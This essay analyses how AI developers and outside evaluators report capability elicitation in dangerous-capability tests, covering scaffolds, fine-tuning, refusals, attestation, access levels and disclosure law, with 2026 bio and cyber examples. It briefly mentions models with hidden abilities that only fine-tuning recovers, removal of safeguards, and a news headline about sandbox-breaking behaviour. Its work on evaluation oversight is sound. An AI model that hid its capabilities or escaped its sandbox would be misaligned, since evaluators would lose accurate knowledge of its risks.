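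According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. METR (2025), an outside reviewer, recommended changes to the methods, and OpenAI made several of them. METR asked for biology training data more like ProtocolQA, the test on laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added the dataset with planted errors. METR also asked how many failures were due to refusals, and OpenAI included results for a version trained only against refusals, which help readers separate the gain from compliance from the gain in skill. OpenAI responded less directly to METR's request to clarify what attackers with few resources could do, since the threat model in the paper describes an attacker with a large budget.

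Outsiders could check some of the work because they had the released weights. They could run the original model on public tests, build their own protocols with planted errors and try to fine-tune the model further. They could not repeat OpenAI's training run or examine the models it produced. Outsiders could refute OpenAI's conclusion more easily than they could confirm it. A much higher score from an outside team would show that OpenAI had underestimated the risk, but a lower score would establish little, because the team's methods might be worse than OpenAI's.

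Readers also had no way to judge how the team's spending compared with the attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues include a graph of biology scores over the course of training, but describe its horizontal axis only as linear in the number of training steps. The graph shows whether the score was still rising, but readers cannot convert the steps into money. The team may have spent more than its imagined attacker or only a small fraction as much. One sentence giving its computing costs and staff hours would have settled this without making the method any easier to copy.

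## Sharing full details with a restricted audience

A public description of an enhancement usually omits details that another team would need to reproduce the result, so readers have to trust the evaluator about them. The evaluator can reduce this reliance on trust by sharing the details with a few outsiders, such as experts who will use them in their own tests or reviewers who will tell the public whether the details support the result.

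### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological evaluations, which also suggests publishing effort estimates, sorts the contents of a report into three tiers. As a precaution, information goes to a wider audience only if there is high confidence that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it holds |
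|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question, scientific field, models tested, general methods, example tasks, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, model enhancements |
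| 3. Private | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

Enhancements are in the second tier because other evaluators need them to interpret and reproduce a score, but publishing them might lead malicious users to a dangerous ability. They are also there because the experts consulted did not reach a consensus.

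The brief is inconsistent about how much detail belongs in this tier. Its table lists "High-Level Model Enhancements", the text below the table describes "Details of Model Enhancements", and a footnote would allow high-level principles such as tool use to be public. A developer who followed the table would tell only trusted experts that it had used a scaffold, while one who followed the footnote could tell everyone and show the experts the design. The second reading makes more sense because the Forum wants trusted experts to be able to reproduce results, which they can't do from a high-level description.

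The fine-tuning method counts as an enhancement, but the specific data that made a model better at a biology benchmark belong in the third tier. A trusted laboratory could therefore learn how the developer fine-tuned the model without being able to repeat the training. It also couldn't check whether the data closely resembled the test questions, which would inflate the score.

There is some reason to keep the data in a smaller group, since any recipient might leak them. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three recipients and 18% with twenty. Leaked expert training data could also do more damage than a leaked scaffold. But adding one outside reviewer would not enlarge the group much, and the Forum allows government agencies into the third tier where appropriate.

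The Forum also wants evaluators who use public benchmarks to publish their methods in full, but does not specify whether this includes enhancements. If it does, evaluators would publish a scaffold they used on a public benchmark but restrict the same scaffold if they used it on a private one, even though it would be equally useful to someone trying to misuse a model.

The Forum also does not specify how someone joins a trusted network or what members may do with the details. These rules matter because the second tier includes other developers. A company may be willing to show its best scaffold to a government laboratory but, for reasons unrelated to safety, not to a competitor.

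Information about a vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The Forum does not propose a similar release date for enhancements. Such a date would be harder to justify, because a developer can't fix a scaffold the way it fixes a vulnerability.

The Forum wrote the tiers for biology and calls them preliminary. They would fit hacking tests less well, because restricting an ordinary hacking scaffold would do little to stop attackers who already have agents like PentAGI, and it would keep the scaffold from defenders outside the network.

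### Three audiences with different needs

ISED's post on disclosure also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developer or owner of the system. However, its default is the opposite, that evaluators should be as transparent as possible and decide deliberately what to withhold.

The schemes also differ in how their audiences relate. Each of the Forum's tiers is meant for a narrower group than the one before, while in ISED's scheme the developer should see some details that trusted outsiders might not need, such as a full account of a vulnerability it has to fix. But the developer is also the party most likely to train its next model on the test questions, which would make the test useless. ISED therefore proposes holding back a large share of the questions and suggests that impartial third parties keep them. Similarly, SecureBio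 already withholds the solutions to its private tasks from developers, and it reports only overall scores so that they cannot train for particular tasks.

Evaluators could share jailbreak methods with trusted actors such as government members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, and they may not all have the staff or secure facilities to review a dangerous dataset, so an evaluator would probably have to choose a recipient for each kind of detail.

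ISED is less specific than the Forum about enhancements. It asks evaluators to report the model version, the temperature and the prompts, and to withhold findings from adversarial testing that could help malicious users. A jailbreak is clearly one of the findings to withhold. A scaffold that makes a model better at hacking could fall under either instruction, because it is a setting that affects the score and an attacker could also use it.

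When test data are too dangerous to publish, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they created and validated the data, perhaps with a few synthetic examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could receive the actual data. The same arrangement would work for fine-tuning data, and would let a trusted laboratory repeat a training run that it could not repeat under the Forum's tiers.

### How attestation would work

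When an evaluator shares details with trusted experts, the public learns nothing unless one of them reports back. McCaslin and colleagues build such a report into STREAM. It takes the form of an attestation, a public statement by an independent party that has seen the withheld details and judged them. The process has four steps:

1. The developer leaves a sensitive detail, such as part of a scaffold's design, out of its model report.
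2. It gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute.
3. It confirms in the model report that it has shared this specific information.
4. The independent body reviews the detail and provides a statement, which the developer includes in the report.

A developer who follows these steps loses no points for the omission. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria where they expect sensitive details, but developers may use an attestation for any detail they reasonably believe the public should not have.

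The criteria on elicitation apply this unevenly. If only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous, the developer should provide an attestation that it was. For methods of getting around safeguards, the footnote to the criterion requires only that the developer share them with at least one third party, although STREAM's general principle also calls for an attestation. An institute that has received a list of jailbreaks may think they were a weak attempt, but readers won't know unless it publishes its opinion.

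In one piece of STREAM's sample text, a fictional developer reports that six US government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods in detail. They confirmed that its testing covered the abilities most relevant to the threat. But this is the developer's summary of what the experts concluded. Readers can't tell whether the experts read the scaffold's code, ran it or only read a description of it. A more useful attestation would come from the reviewers and answer those questions, as in this invented example:

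> We are a government institute and received no payment for this review. Over 20 working days, three of our engineers read the developer's scaffold code, a description of its fine-tuning data and 200 transcripts we chose at random. We repeated the test with the developer's setup and got 54%, compared with its reported 52%. Our own scaffold, which took eight days to build, got 57%. We could not fine-tune the model ourselves. We believe the developer's scaffold was at least as good as one the attackers in its threat model could build. The withheld details do not change the report's conclusion, but we cannot judge whether better fine-tuning data would change it.

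This statement reveals no code or data, but it tells readers who did the review, how long it took, what the reviewers saw and what they did with it. It also distinguishes the part of the elicitation the reviewers could check from the part they couldn't. Choosing the transcripts at random is important because a developer who picked them could leave out the runs in which the scaffold broke down.

Later results could also prove the statement wrong. If a second institute with the same access built a simple scaffold that scored 75%, readers would know that the first had missed something. A statement that reviewers "found the elicitation appropriate" doesn't specify what would have been inappropriate, so no later result could contradict it, and readers have little to rely on besides the reviewers' reputation.

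An independent body can also receive information before a test. In another of STREAM's samples, the fictional developer gives the British and American government institutes a list of the results that would raise the model's risk rating, so the developer can't quietly change the list after seeing the scores. A developer could submit its elicitation plan in the same way. The institute could later confirm that the developer had tried every enhancement in the plan, or report that the developer had stopped early when the score came close to a threshold.

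Some attestations come from the developer itself. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI attested to METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of the least information a developer might give an outside evaluator. Such a statement could help the evaluator, because a developer that had obtained much higher scores would have to disclose the conflict or make a false statement. But it gives the public no independent check on the developer's tests, since the developer is vouching for its own results.

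### Who decides what to redact

An independent reviewer may still depend on the developer, which may pay for the review, controls access to the model, and can choose a different reviewer next time. Under STREAM, the developer also publishes the reviewer's statement in its own report. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses some of these problems by setting minimum conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, a forum member that helped develop the standard, has described publicly how it applies the rules, along with further practices of its own.

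By default, SecureBio discloses the scaffolds, tools and other settings it used. It also reports which versions of the model it had access to and for how long. It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and a different party takes the lead on each.

SecureBio decides what is hazardous by checking whether the material falls within a reference set called the BioTIER refusal set, consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. To protect intellectual property, the developer reads the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but it has no authority to remove results to hide the model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

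Suppose that evaluators find a model can pass a test of a dangerous capability, but only with a search tool whose design the developer gave them in confidence. The developer could ask them to remove the design from the report, but not the score. The evaluators would then have to consider what readers lose by the redaction. Readers lose little if a novice could replace the tool with an ordinary search engine. But if a specialist team took months to build it, readers need to know that, and the evaluators could say so without describing the design.

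The rule is harder to apply when a redaction has a genuine commercial purpose but also makes an unfavourable result hard to understand. An evaluator can't always tell which effect the developer wanted. The statement about whether redactions affect the conclusions helps because it concerns their effect on readers, so the evaluator doesn't have to prove a motive.

SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no funding for others. It discloses which arrangement applies and never takes funding that depends on the results. Where publication is appropriate, it releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that its findings do not appear out of context. If a developer then quoted only the reassuring part of an attestation, readers could find the rest.

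These rules reduce the developer's influence over the report, but they can't guarantee that evaluators will get enough access to the model to write a good one. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, but the developer can refuse. If it does, SecureBio states publicly that its access was insufficient. A developer that expects such a statement might choose a less demanding evaluator, so a common standard would be more effective than one organisation's policy.

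### What outside reviewers need to see

According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), outside assessors can confirm a developer's evaluations and claims, provide an independent method, or add expertise the developer lacks. Assessors mainly need the developer's records to confirm a claim about elicitation, but they mainly need access to the model if they are to elicit it independently.

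Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of access and add the time available as a third. They combine the three into access levels AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. The table shows the parts most relevant to enhancements.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's tests | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, the model's written reasoning, a version without refusals, the option to turn filters off | The developer's assertions, including about its elicitation techniques | At least 20 working days |
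| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the reviewers' own data, control over sampling, the probabilities of output tokens | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | The model's internal activity, fine-tuning with a training objective of the reviewers' choice | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Reviewers at AL1 can try their own prompts and scaffolds. If they can't beat the developer's score, they can report that, but they can't attest that the developer's elicitation was thorough because they can't check its account of what it did. With the description at AL2, they can judge whether the method was sensible. With the transcripts at AL3, they can check whether it worked as described, and might find refusals like those Dubois and colleagues found in their hacking tests.

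Charnock and colleagues also place the detailed architecture of an agent's scaffolding at AL3, the highest level, because a leak of these details could help attackers and expose commercially sensitive methods. They mean the scaffold in the deployed product, which may differ from the one the developer used in its tests. Reviewers would need both to judge how well the tests represent what users can do.

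Fine-tuning access at AL2 matters most when prompting has failed. Some of the models in *The Elicitation Game* had a hidden programming ability that only fine-tuning could recover, so reviewers limited to AL1 could have attested in good faith that those models lacked it.

Token probabilities also make measurements more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 20% of the time. Reviewers who ask it 100 times will typically miss the true figure by about 4 percentage points (√(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04). If they can see the probability the model gives each answer, they can read the 20% directly. This works best when the model answers immediately, because any reasoning before the answer can change the probabilities from one attempt to the next.

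Reviewers have often had much less time than any of these levels allows. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. An attestation after a week may therefore mean only that familiar methods found nothing new. More documents would not help much, because the reviewers would have no time to read them. But during a longer review, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the reviewers with results for an outdated version.

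More access also gives reviewers more to leak. Someone who works with several developers may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. A developer can limit these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and giving reviewers accounts that expire automatically. It can also log which files they open, or have them read the most sensitive documents on its premises. Other industries use similar precautions. Setting them up takes staff time, however, and companies may not have people with the necessary experience.

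Charnock and colleagues believe that leading companies could provide AL2 today. They say outside evaluators have not yet tried AL3, which gives full access to a model's internals, on closed models. But they relied on public information, so some private arrangements may already go further.

The information column is more important for an attestation about elicitation than the levels as a whole. A developer could let reviewers read its transcripts without giving them access to the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues allow for combining access from different levels, and fine-tuning from AL2 with transcripts from AL3 would suit such an attestation better than either level alone.

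### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in 2025, applies to the most capable models. Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, for example with scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computing power. The chapter also calls for reproducible evaluations. Signatories can support this by giving the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, secure access to the evaluation code and elicitation techniques.

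The regulator receives much more than the public. Signatories must describe in their report to the AI Office how they elicited the model. They publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. They may remove material that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not specifically require the public summary to describe enhancements, so a developer could give the AI Office a complete account of its scaffold without telling the public that it had used one.

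The Code also entitles outside evaluators to "appropriate" access but does not specify what counts as appropriate. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories should provide the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where these suit the risk and the method. At least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. They read AL1 as the minimum the Code requires but acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently.

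Regulators may be able to examine a model themselves. The AI Act mentions access through an API and other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, reports that a draft EU measure would extend this access to the model's weights, the systems it runs on and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Under this wording, regulators could presumably ask for any low-refusal version or private scaffold that employees can use. They could then test the elicitation instead of relying on the developer's account of it.

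California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, focuses on what developers tell the public. Before or when they release a new frontier model, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

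These rules resemble the first half of STREAM's attestation process. The developer has to disclose that something is missing and why, but no independent body has to review the missing material and report to the public. SB 53 also doesn't require a summary to include scaffolds, fine-tuning or computing budgets. A developer could therefore summarise a low score without mentioning that the model had no tools, and it wouldn't have to explain the omission because it hadn't redacted anything.

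## What developers and evaluators have disclosed

Readers depend on what developers choose to publish about enhancements. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, the reporting standard they had all helped write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available at the time.

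### Three reports from 2025

For most of the chemical and biological tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. Google's report had only one initial assessor because time was short. All three researchers then reviewed the judgements together, settling disagreements by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

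The count covers 23 criteria instead of STREAM's full 28, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives (a test has either human or automated grading, for example). For 16 of the 23, at least one of the three reports met the criterion at least partly, and for 8 of those, at least one met it fully. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google's met more than 5 of 19.

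No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. One of the seven concerns elicitation, and a brief list of methods would have met its minimum. Many developers gave some basic information about elicitation, but Reed and colleagues thought readers needed more to judge whether a score was close to the model's true ability. The seven also included an example question from the test and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

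Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out details of elicitation because the details might help attackers or be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues have no direct evidence of the companies' motives. Some developers may not have thought the details important, since STREAM did not yet exist when they wrote their reports.

The comparison covers only three reports, one domain and one season. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already ahead in reporting these tests, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports them. They acknowledge that others could reasonably score the same reports differently.

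One of their case studies concerns SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer, but SecureBio recommends a harder format in which they have to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

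OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. But OpenAI did not explain that both models might have reached the ceiling of the easier version. The format is part of the test, not an enhancement of the model, but an unexplained enhancement can hide a difference between models in the same way. If testers gave two models so many attempts that both solved nearly every task, the scores would match even if one model needed far fewer attempts.

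Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues asked whether developers test their models both with and without safeguards and report both results. Testing without safeguards estimates what someone could do after getting around them, and testing with safeguards measures how well they work.

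| Developer and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores and methods | Scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | Dangerous-capability tests; a statement that refusals had increased, without rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical, biological and nuclear tests) | One sentence that does not specify the version | The same sentence |
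| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Nothing | A brief test of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Nothing | Nothing |

Google's omission mattered because its cloud customers could then fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data. Bowen and colleagues thought these customers could trivially remove the safeguards. Developers also used some unclear terms. Anthropic did not report how often its "low-refusal" version still refused, and Meta's models refused some hacking requests even in tests the company described as "without guardrails".

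Outside evaluators, including METR and AISI, had mostly tested models with their safeguards on, perhaps because companies gave them nothing else.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show why readers need both results. They used multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate what models knew, and 39 dangerous open-ended requests to measure how often the models complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the requests and o1 with only 10–15%. The knowledge scores alone would not have shown this difference in safeguards.

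OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their reporting, and both companies' September 2026 reports include results from helpful-only (low-refusal) versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both the ordinary and helpful-only models on three new biology tests. The ordinary model scored higher on predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.40 versus 0.35), but the helpful-only model did slightly better on the other two tests. If OpenAI had run only one version, it would have underestimated the model on at least one test. OpenAI also gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra before release, along with two versions that had safeguards.

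### Biological tests in 2026 reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from Dyno Therapeutics that involve adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus that carries genes into cells in gene therapy. The model must predict how well altered versions of the virus's protein shell will assemble. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, came out two days before OpenAI's. The table compares how the two companies describe their AAV tests.

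| Detail | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn from 5,000 measured sequences, then predict 1,100 others | Predict 1,000 sequences with no measured examples from the test |
| Scaffold | Not described | Not described, apart from an instruction to keep improving the solution |
| Tools | Python, web search, a computer without a stated GPU | Machine-learning software, one H100 GPU, no internet |
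| Model version | Not clear for this score | Final version |
| Time and tokens | Not stated | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens |
| Attempts | Not stated | Eight in each condition |
| Alternative conditions | None | Five, with different data and biological models available |
| Staff effort on elicitation | Not stated | Not stated |

Readers can learn much more from Anthropic's description than from OpenAI's about what a misuser would need. A person could rent one GPU for a day, so the result does not depend on resources that only a large company has. The five conditions work as ablations, showing how well the model does with its own reasoning and how much it gains from a published protein model or a set of training sequences. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, but does not say whether more time or attempts would have closed the gap.

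Listing these conditions reveals nothing hazardous for either company, so fear of misuse is a poor explanation for leaving them out. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the card for an earlier OpenAI model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's longer ones, and the reporting on the AAV tests fits that impression.

Anthropic's card also has gaps. Near the start of the risk section, Anthropic states that it ran all of the section's evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. It later explains that several scores on tests related to known weapons came from an earlier helpful-only version, but it doesn't identify those scores in the text. It refers readers to previous cards for full descriptions of those tests, and would get no credit for those descriptions under STREAM.

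A second test from Dyno has the same problem as the invented results table in STREAM. Mythos 5.1 studies measurements of RNA sequences and designs new sequences. In the basic version, it had two hours of tool use and 1 million tokens. In another version, Anthropic gave it eight reports from an older model's attempts, with their scores, and it improved on every measure. But Anthropic also raised the limits to 24 hours and 2 million tokens, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reports and how much from the higher limits.

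The most consequential omission concerns Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic based this partly on weaknesses that experts found when they worked with the model, such as a lack of original ideas. It reports that better scaffolding and prompting partly fixed these weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". It does not say how many hours this effort took, who carried it out, which scaffolds they tried, how much each one helped, or whether the model was still improving when they stopped.

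Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks later, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses the company had found in Mythos 5.1.

### How the treatment of refusals changes a score

OpenAI's card is clearer about refusals. It reports each main biology score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success, which gives an upper limit on what the model might know. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% as measured and 90.0% adjusted, which correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals.

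OpenAI's threshold for this test was 80%, based on the most common answers from experts, so the model scored below it before the adjustment and above it afterwards. The model also scored above the threshold when counting only the questions it answered (38/44, or 86%).

Outside evaluators may adjust for refusals differently than developers do. On the VCT, which OpenAI now runs in the harder format that SecureBio recommends, Astra scored 55.8% as measured and 63.1% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio excluded the questions Astra refused and reported a score of 57.8%. Excluding refusals would have made OpenAI's score about 60% (0.558/0.927), assuming OpenAI had marked them all wrong. The remaining difference of about 2 points is small enough that it could be due to chance.

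Anthropic's results show that a change in test software can affect scores. Anthropic updated its version of the VCT to control how much newer models reason. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Their order reversed on the new version, where Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not think these differences are meaningful, and it published both sets of scores so readers can judge for themselves.

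### Cyber tests and the Critical threshold

OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. If developers disclose less about more dangerous models, the Astra card is likely to be an example.

OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. They only supervised, and could not give it ideas or steer its research. The security company Irregular separately tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The table shows what OpenAI discloses about each test.

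| Detail | OpenAI's browser test | Irregular's FrontierCyber, as OpenAI summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with up to 64 subagents | Not described |
| Tools | Web access, source code, debuggers and disassemblers | An isolated environment without public internet |
| Fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time and cost | 29 hours to the first success, then 12 more; no tokens or cost | Cost per solution about a third of Sol's across all of Irregular's tests |
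| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human effort | Supervision only; hours not stated | Not stated |
| Withheld | Product names, detailed configurations, how the exploits work | Details of newly found flaws, which Irregular is disclosing to the makers |

OpenAI says more about the scaffold here than it does for the AAV test, although the AAV test concerns a field in which it rates Astra at the lower level of High. It also volunteers that the browser version Astra first broke into lacked some of the protections in the released product, which makes the result less impressive. Because of those added protections, Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release.

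OpenAI withholds the browser's name because its makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. That reason is specific and temporary, and readers can interpret the result without the name. Astra also solved 10 of 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, an internal test. OpenAI withholds the names of the affected software there too, because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown.

The missing budget is harder to justify. The 29 hours could represent 1,856 hours of agent work if 64 subagents worked throughout, or perhaps closer to 100 if only a few were active at a time. The first would probably cost far more, so readers need the budget to judge whether a small criminal group could afford the attack. They also can't tell whether Astra succeeded on its only attempt or on one of many. Publishing the budget or the number of attempts would give an attacker little practical help.

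On public cyber tests, OpenAI describes the scoring in more detail than the setup. For ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, it combined the results of five attempts and gave full credit for a flaw if any attempt achieved full control. It does not name the scaffold. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have remembered some of the flaws from training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI had also changed the scoring and the test software slightly since its previous card, which raised scores a little. Anthropic reports ExploitBench results for Mythos 5.1 as well, but comparing the two companies' scores would require checking that they used the same scoring.

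OpenAI introduces all these tests with a general statement that it tried various elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound. According to Reed and colleagues, it made the same point about lower bounds in its o3 report a year earlier. The statement is true, but it doesn't help readers estimate how far the model's real ability might exceed the bound.

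The Astra card therefore gives little sign that reaching the Critical level made OpenAI disclose less about its enhancements. In August 2026, before the release, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and said it was sharing this to be transparent. Shortly before launch, OpenAI promised to put more details of its tests in the system card.

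This is weak evidence about what other developers would do, or what OpenAI would do with a more sensitive scaffold. Codex is a commercial product, so naming it revealed no secret. A misuser who reads the card learns that an ordinary scaffold was enough, but still needs a version of Astra that will carry out the work. OpenAI initially gave only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. If OpenAI had needed a custom scaffold to reach the same result, it would have had safety and commercial reasons to keep the design private. The disclosure is also hard to compare directly with OpenAI's earlier practice, because the company retired the tests it had used to assess High capability once models began to score near the maximum.

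### Omitted details and privately shared details

Where an entry is marked "not stated", the developer may have given the details to a government institute, kept them internally, or never recorded them.

OpenAI sometimes makes clear which of these applies. It wrote three detailed scenarios of biological or chemical attacks to test its safeguards, and withheld them from the public as possible information hazards, citing the Frontier Model Forum. It says it shared this material with "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation, but it does not name them or report what they concluded, so this falls short of an attestation. OpenAI also has an internal report on Astra's safeguards that contains details that might help attackers. Its Safety Advisory Group used that report when advising on the launch.

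Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the missing details about elicitation. Regulators may know more than the public. The EU's Code of Practice requires Anthropic to describe its elicitation to the AI Office, and Anthropic says it has a compliance framework for meeting its obligations under the Code. If Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.1, the AI Office may know what "persistent effort" involved.

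Readers should be equally careful when judging what outside evaluators choose to disclose, because a developer's summary of their work is much shorter than a full report. In its summary of SecureBio's tests, OpenAI reports that Astra was among the first models to design usable proteins within the "time and compute constraints", but does not give the constraints, scaffolds or tools. SecureBio discloses scaffolds and tools by default in its own reports, so their absence from OpenAI's card is not evidence that SecureBio wanted to keep them secret.

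News coverage leaves out even more detail. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The article names AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers, but it does not describe their methods or give the scaffold, token budget or number of attempts behind Anthropic's two scores. Readers of the article alone could not tell whether the 8-point difference came from the model or from the test conditions.

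## Where experts disagree about the right level of transparency

The Frontier Model Forum recorded the dispute over model enhancements in two footnotes to its March 2025 brief on biological evaluations. In one, it reports "some disagreement among experts" about how openly to report enhancements. In the other, it says that many experts wanted public disclosure, but not enough for the Forum to put enhancements in its public tier. The Forum doesn't name the experts, count them or give the objectors' reasons.

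The brief describes its tiers both as an emerging expert consensus and as the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed those firms as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six were already members when the brief came out. The tiers would keep these companies' own enhancements out of public reports, which might benefit the companies commercially even if it did nothing for safety. The safety argument could still be right, but readers can't tell whether the objectors worked for the companies or were independent biosecurity specialists.

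The Forum's precautionary rule also affects the outcome, because it keeps a detail restricted unless there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. Suppose 14 of 20 experts want evaluators to publish a scaffold and 6 object. Under the Forum's rule, the 14 have to persuade the 6, whereas under ISED's default "to maximize transparency", the 6 would have to justify withholding the scaffold. The same experts could therefore produce opposite policies without changing their beliefs about the risk.

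### Public detail by default

McCaslin and colleagues argue for detailed public reporting because outsiders can't easily verify that a test team drew out everything a model can do. Without enough detail to judge the elicitation themselves, readers have to rely on a developer that is assessing its own work, often against a commercial deadline. Good documentation can also prevent excessive caution, for example by showing that a worrying score depended on help that few people seeking to misuse the model could get.

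Some experts cite companies that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. These cases show why people distrust a company's account of its own tests. They are less useful for deciding how much to publish about enhancements, because publishing emissions or drug-trial data would not have given anyone a method for causing harm.

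Reed and colleagues add that evaluation is a young science and that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure. More detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts find problems and suggest better methods.

Some biosecurity specialists share this view. Two of the people who wrote STREAM work at SecureBio, which discloses its own scaffolds and tools by default and withholds hazardous material. McCaslin and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their examples of information hazards are instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. All of these concern weapons rather than ways of improving a model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that some elicitation details may also be sensitive, and they accept an attestation in place of those details.

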